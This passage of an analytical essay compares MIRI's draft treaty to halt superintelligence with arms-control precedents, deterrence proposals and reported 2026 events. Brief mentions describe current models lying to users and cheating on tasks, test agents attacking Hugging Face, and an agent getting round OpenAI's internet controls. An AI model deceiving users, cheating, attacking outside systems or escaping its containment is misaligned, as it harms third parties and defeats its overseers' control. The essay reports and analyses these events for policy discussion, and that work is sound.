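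Estimates from the smallest classes are also very uncertain. Under the assumptions behind the 25 per cent estimate, two failures and no successes put the true rate between about 2 and 63 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. Adding a single success would raise the estimate to 40 per cent. If Truman had taken his scientists' advice in 1950 and the Soviet Union had followed, the narrow class would contain one success and one failure, and the rule would give 50 per cent.

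## Why do some AI researchers now propose treaties modelled on these precedents?

In 2013 MIRI studied how well governments would handle AGI and came away doubtful. In November 2025 four of its researchers published a draft treaty that relies on governments to prevent superintelligence. Nearly all of the treaty's 15 articles have notes naming earlier treaties or laws as models. In the meantime MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment before superintelligence arrived, though it still did not trust governments.

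### What changed at MIRI

MIRI worked on the theory of alignment for most of its existence. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it announced that policy and public communication would now come ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public debate had opened up after the release of ChatGPT.

Scher and colleagues support the pessimistic part of this argument with present-day failures. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers try to prevent, and some models lie to users or cheat on tasks. If developers can't fix these problems, they are unlikely to align a superintelligence, and they might not get a second chance if they fail.

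The hopeful part of the argument has less support. Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would act. The 2013 study had given reason to doubt this, because officials dismissed clear warnings before the financial crisis.

Some AI researchers want a treaty because they think a national pause would gain too little time. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years, but they think alignment could take decades.

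### The draft, clause by clause

The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the system, and either country could veto its decisions.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could still use them to run existing AI systems.

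| What the draft requires | Models its drafters name | Where it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops superintelligence | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the protocol on blinding lasers | It has no exception for countries that are ahead |
| A cap on training | The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | Officials could lower the cap at once for 30 days if delay were dangerous |
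| Owners declare and gather their chips | Ship lists in the 1922 treaty and data exchanges under START I | It covers private commercial property |
| Inspectors follow new chips from the factory | Checks outside missile plants under the INF Treaty, and Western export controls in the Cold War | It covers a large civilian industry |
| Inspectors check what chips are doing | IAEA cameras and seals, and shared missile-test data under START I | It depends on technical methods that are still experimental |
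| Bans on some AI research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the Asilomar conference | It stops research in every member country |
| Short-notice inspections and protection for informers | The Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1992 American law that gave visas to Soviet scientists | Members must offer informers asylum |
| Force as a last resort | The UN Charter, cyber-sabotage and air strikes against Iran, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 | Members agree in advance not to retaliate |
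| Twelve months' notice to leave | The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty | A country that leaves must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

One rule in MIRI's draft treaty follows the logic of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors need not work out what a developer intended. But the 1946 report proposed international ownership of the dangerous plants, whereas MIRI's draft would leave chips in private hands.

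The 1974 test ban is a good model for the cap on AI, and its problems suggest what the cap would face. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Inspectors inside a data centre could count operations more easily than seismologists could estimate kilotons, but the cap would raise a similar dispute over any site inspectors could not enter.

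The limit on chips fits the cap on training fairly well. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft also bans research because the compute needed for a given level of ability could fall. If it fell to a third every year, then after two years the same chips could reach in under three months a level of ability that would take them two years today.

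### The weakest borrowings

The research ban has the least precedent. The Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, but American laboratories went on designing weapons. In his 2025 talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher also cited the biological and chemical weapons conventions as evidence that the international community forbids some research. However, the Biological Weapons Convention does not ban research. Scientists did stop some research in the Asilomar case, but only briefly and in a narrow area.

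Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Those scientists had tiny salaries, and their state had collapsed. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so a similar offer to them would cost far more.

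The draft copies the chemical treaty's challenge inspections but makes them easier to block. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires every member of the Executive Council to agree. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The drafters presumably kept this veto because neither country would sign without it, just as the Soviet Union insisted on a veto in 1946. Each country could still use its own satellites and spies, and act on what it found.

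The draft treaty allows cyber-sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities if sanctions and diplomacy fail. In every modern example the drafters give, a stronger country attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. None of these is a precedent for an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, which are the cases the treaty would most depend on.

Scher and colleagues admit that their withdrawal rules go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. The rules would be useful against a country like that, but a superpower that had decided to withdraw would be unlikely to hand over its chips first.

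### What its drafters claim for history

Scher told his audience in August 2025 that the examples are only a response to the charge that regulating AI development would be crazy. The drafters do not claim that these precedents show the treaty would work.

Scher also listed ways in which AI is a harder case, including private ownership and the close link between its benefits and its dangers. People may also expect to earn far more from AI than anyone earned from CFCs, he said. He compared the CFC market, which he put at about $10 billion when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The first figure measures sales and the second share value, and his own rough guess was that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. As a factor that makes AI easier to restrain, he cited the danger it poses to its builder, which nuclear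 weapons do not pose.

In its essay on coalitions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a wartime alliance explains the plan better than non-proliferation does, partly because it shows why rivals would make large sacrifices. Churchill had always opposed communism but backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Communists and Nationalists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40 per cent of its annual output on the fighting. Finally, the institute argues that allies plan for the time after the threat, as they did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944, and that a halt would likewise have to end with a safe way to build advanced AI.

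This analogy explains motive well, but the timing of the historical cases is less encouraging. Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to agree on an alliance in the summer of 1939, when Hitler's intentions were fairly plain. They failed, and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead. The alliance came two years later, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. China's two parties joined forces in 1937, six years after Japan seized Manchuria, and were fighting each other again by early 1941. Both coalitions formed only after an attack, and neither lasted as long as the halt might need to.

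The wartime allies also kept secrets from each other. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, which learned about it from spies. Partners in a halt on AI would need to be far more open. The essay concedes that superintelligence is not an external enemy like a hostile state and that the threat is not yet clear, but says the danger should become clearer with time.

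### Deterrence instead of a ban

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that a country that saw a rival nearing dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres. They argue that if every government knows this, none will rush to build superintelligence. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

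They would add non-proliferation, to keep chips and finished models away from terrorists and rogue states, and would have each country use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces. They do not think a moratorium would hold, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas a threat of sabotage requires a government to judge how close its rival is to a breakthrough inside a closed building. Carlsmith thinks a system of sabotage threats looks dangerously unstable, since countries might learn to protect their projects, but he sees an advantage in that it could emerge from existing rivalries without negotiation. MIRI objects that some governments and companies would want the prize so much that threats would not stop them.

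Despite this dispute, both plans depend on governments being able to find chips and threatening to destroy them. MIRI would have governments agree beforehand on what justifies an attack. This should reduce the chance of an accidental war, but it requires the treaty that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider unrealistic.

### Carlsmith's case for a shorter halt

Carlsmith supports restraint with more reservations than MIRI. He argues that people who oppose it but accept that superintelligence might kill everyone without it are in effect planning to die in those cases. In his example of two countries, which resembles a stag hunt in game theory, each does best to copy the other. A government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat can therefore help cause the cheating.

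Carlsmith also considers the harm of waiting. If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and prevent other disasters, each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. He puts the yearly risk of death for a person alive today at about 0.75 per cent, and the yearly risk of a disaster that destroys humanity's future, leaving AI aside, at about 0.1 per cent. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks the early years of a halt would easily meet this threshold, but is less sure about later decades.

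His main practical doubt is about research that inspectors can't see, and he cites the Soviet germ weapons programme as a parallel. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stop and a secret project has a fraction *f* of their compute, the project catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the halt cuts the rate of progress in half.

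| Secret project's compute, as a share of the leaders' | Time to catch up at the recent pace | Time to catch up at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 0.1% | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce a halt for a few years by controlling compute, but that enforcing one for decades would be much harder. Surveillance strict enough to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening.

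Ending a halt safely would also be difficult. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a neutral regulator and get permission to continue, as aircraft makers do. An international regulator would employ citizens of rival states, and each government would expect its secrets to leak. The Baruch Plan's inspections raised the same problem, but here it would arise at the end of the process. MIRI's draft allows the halt to end eventually but leaves the exact conditions open.

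Carlsmith also worries that a halt could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. He disagrees with campaigners who want the AI safety community to give up technical research and work only on restraint. If halts are likely to be short, researchers need to use them to work on alignment.

### The events of 2026

The first pauses in AI training followed accidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got round OpenAI's internet controls on 20 September, the company said it would pause further training of its most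 capable models. It also dropped a release planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These pauses resemble Asilomar, since the people doing the work stopped particular activities and decided for themselves when to resume. But Berg's committee acted before any accident and asked every laboratory in the world to join, while OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only their own work. The pauses are closer to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. In February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. The companies showed over the summer that they will stop for weeks, but none has shown that it would stop if this meant falling behind permanently.

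The employees who wrote to the American government on 28 July asked for work on the tools that would make a pause possible, a more modest request than a pause itself. The closest precedent is the 1958 Geneva conference of experts, where Western and Soviet scientists worked out how about 180 monitoring posts might detect nuclear tests. Their report gave diplomats something to negotiate over. Within months, though, new American data suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had thought, and opponents of a ban used this effectively in their arguments. Research on monitoring AI could also give arguments to both sides.

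On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Kennedy's June 1963 announcement on atmospheric nuclear tests was a similar limited step that invited a reply, but he offered to refrain from testing, while the two companies offered to let outsiders watch. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

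President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors give it more verification than the Biological Weapons Convention has, but it has less force than the NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar, because a laboratory that broke those guidelines could lose its grant. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his intelligence chief, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

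The US and Chinese governments have also agreed to discuss superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House promised a meeting by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the agreement also includes a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The obvious precedents are the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 and their 1971 agreement to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents that might start a war. Both made it easier to discuss weapons limits later, though neither set any limits itself.

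The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the American aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. The history he cited was of trade, beginning with the first American merchant voyage to China in 1784. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. He spoke of them more warmly after meeting Xi in Shenzhen later in November, but the two governments have not agreed on any limits.

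MIRI had proposed a similar path in six stages. It starts with joint declarations and shared information, then adds secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and introduces binding limits only after that. The two governments have taken up some of the plan's easiest steps. Secure channels also help only if both sides are willing to answer them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

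### Would it come too late?

Some critics object more to the power a halt would give governments than to its timing. Scher and colleagues answer that a race is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. Someone who doubts either point has good reason to fear government monitoring more.

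Other critics accept the danger but think it is too late for a treaty. The LessWrong post on a global pause predicts that no agreement will be reached before superintelligence exists. Some of the drafters' assumptions also quickly became outdated. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's cap and released many of them for anyone to copy. The treaty could not recall these models and could only restrict further large-scale training of them.

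The drafters also assumed that running existing models was fairly safe, because in August 2025 those models did not clearly seem able to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it used its own models to produce the ratings. If that is even roughly right, a ban on large training runs would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to examine what finished models were doing, which the drafters regard as harder and more intrusive.

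The drafters reply that leaders can change their minds suddenly and will then need a draft treaty. The test ban supports this, since diplomats had a draft ready before the Cuban missile crisis. But that draft left out underground tests, and a hurried AI treaty would probably have a similar gap, capping the largest training runs but not restricting research on algorithms. On Carlsmith's figures, such a treaty would gain a few years.
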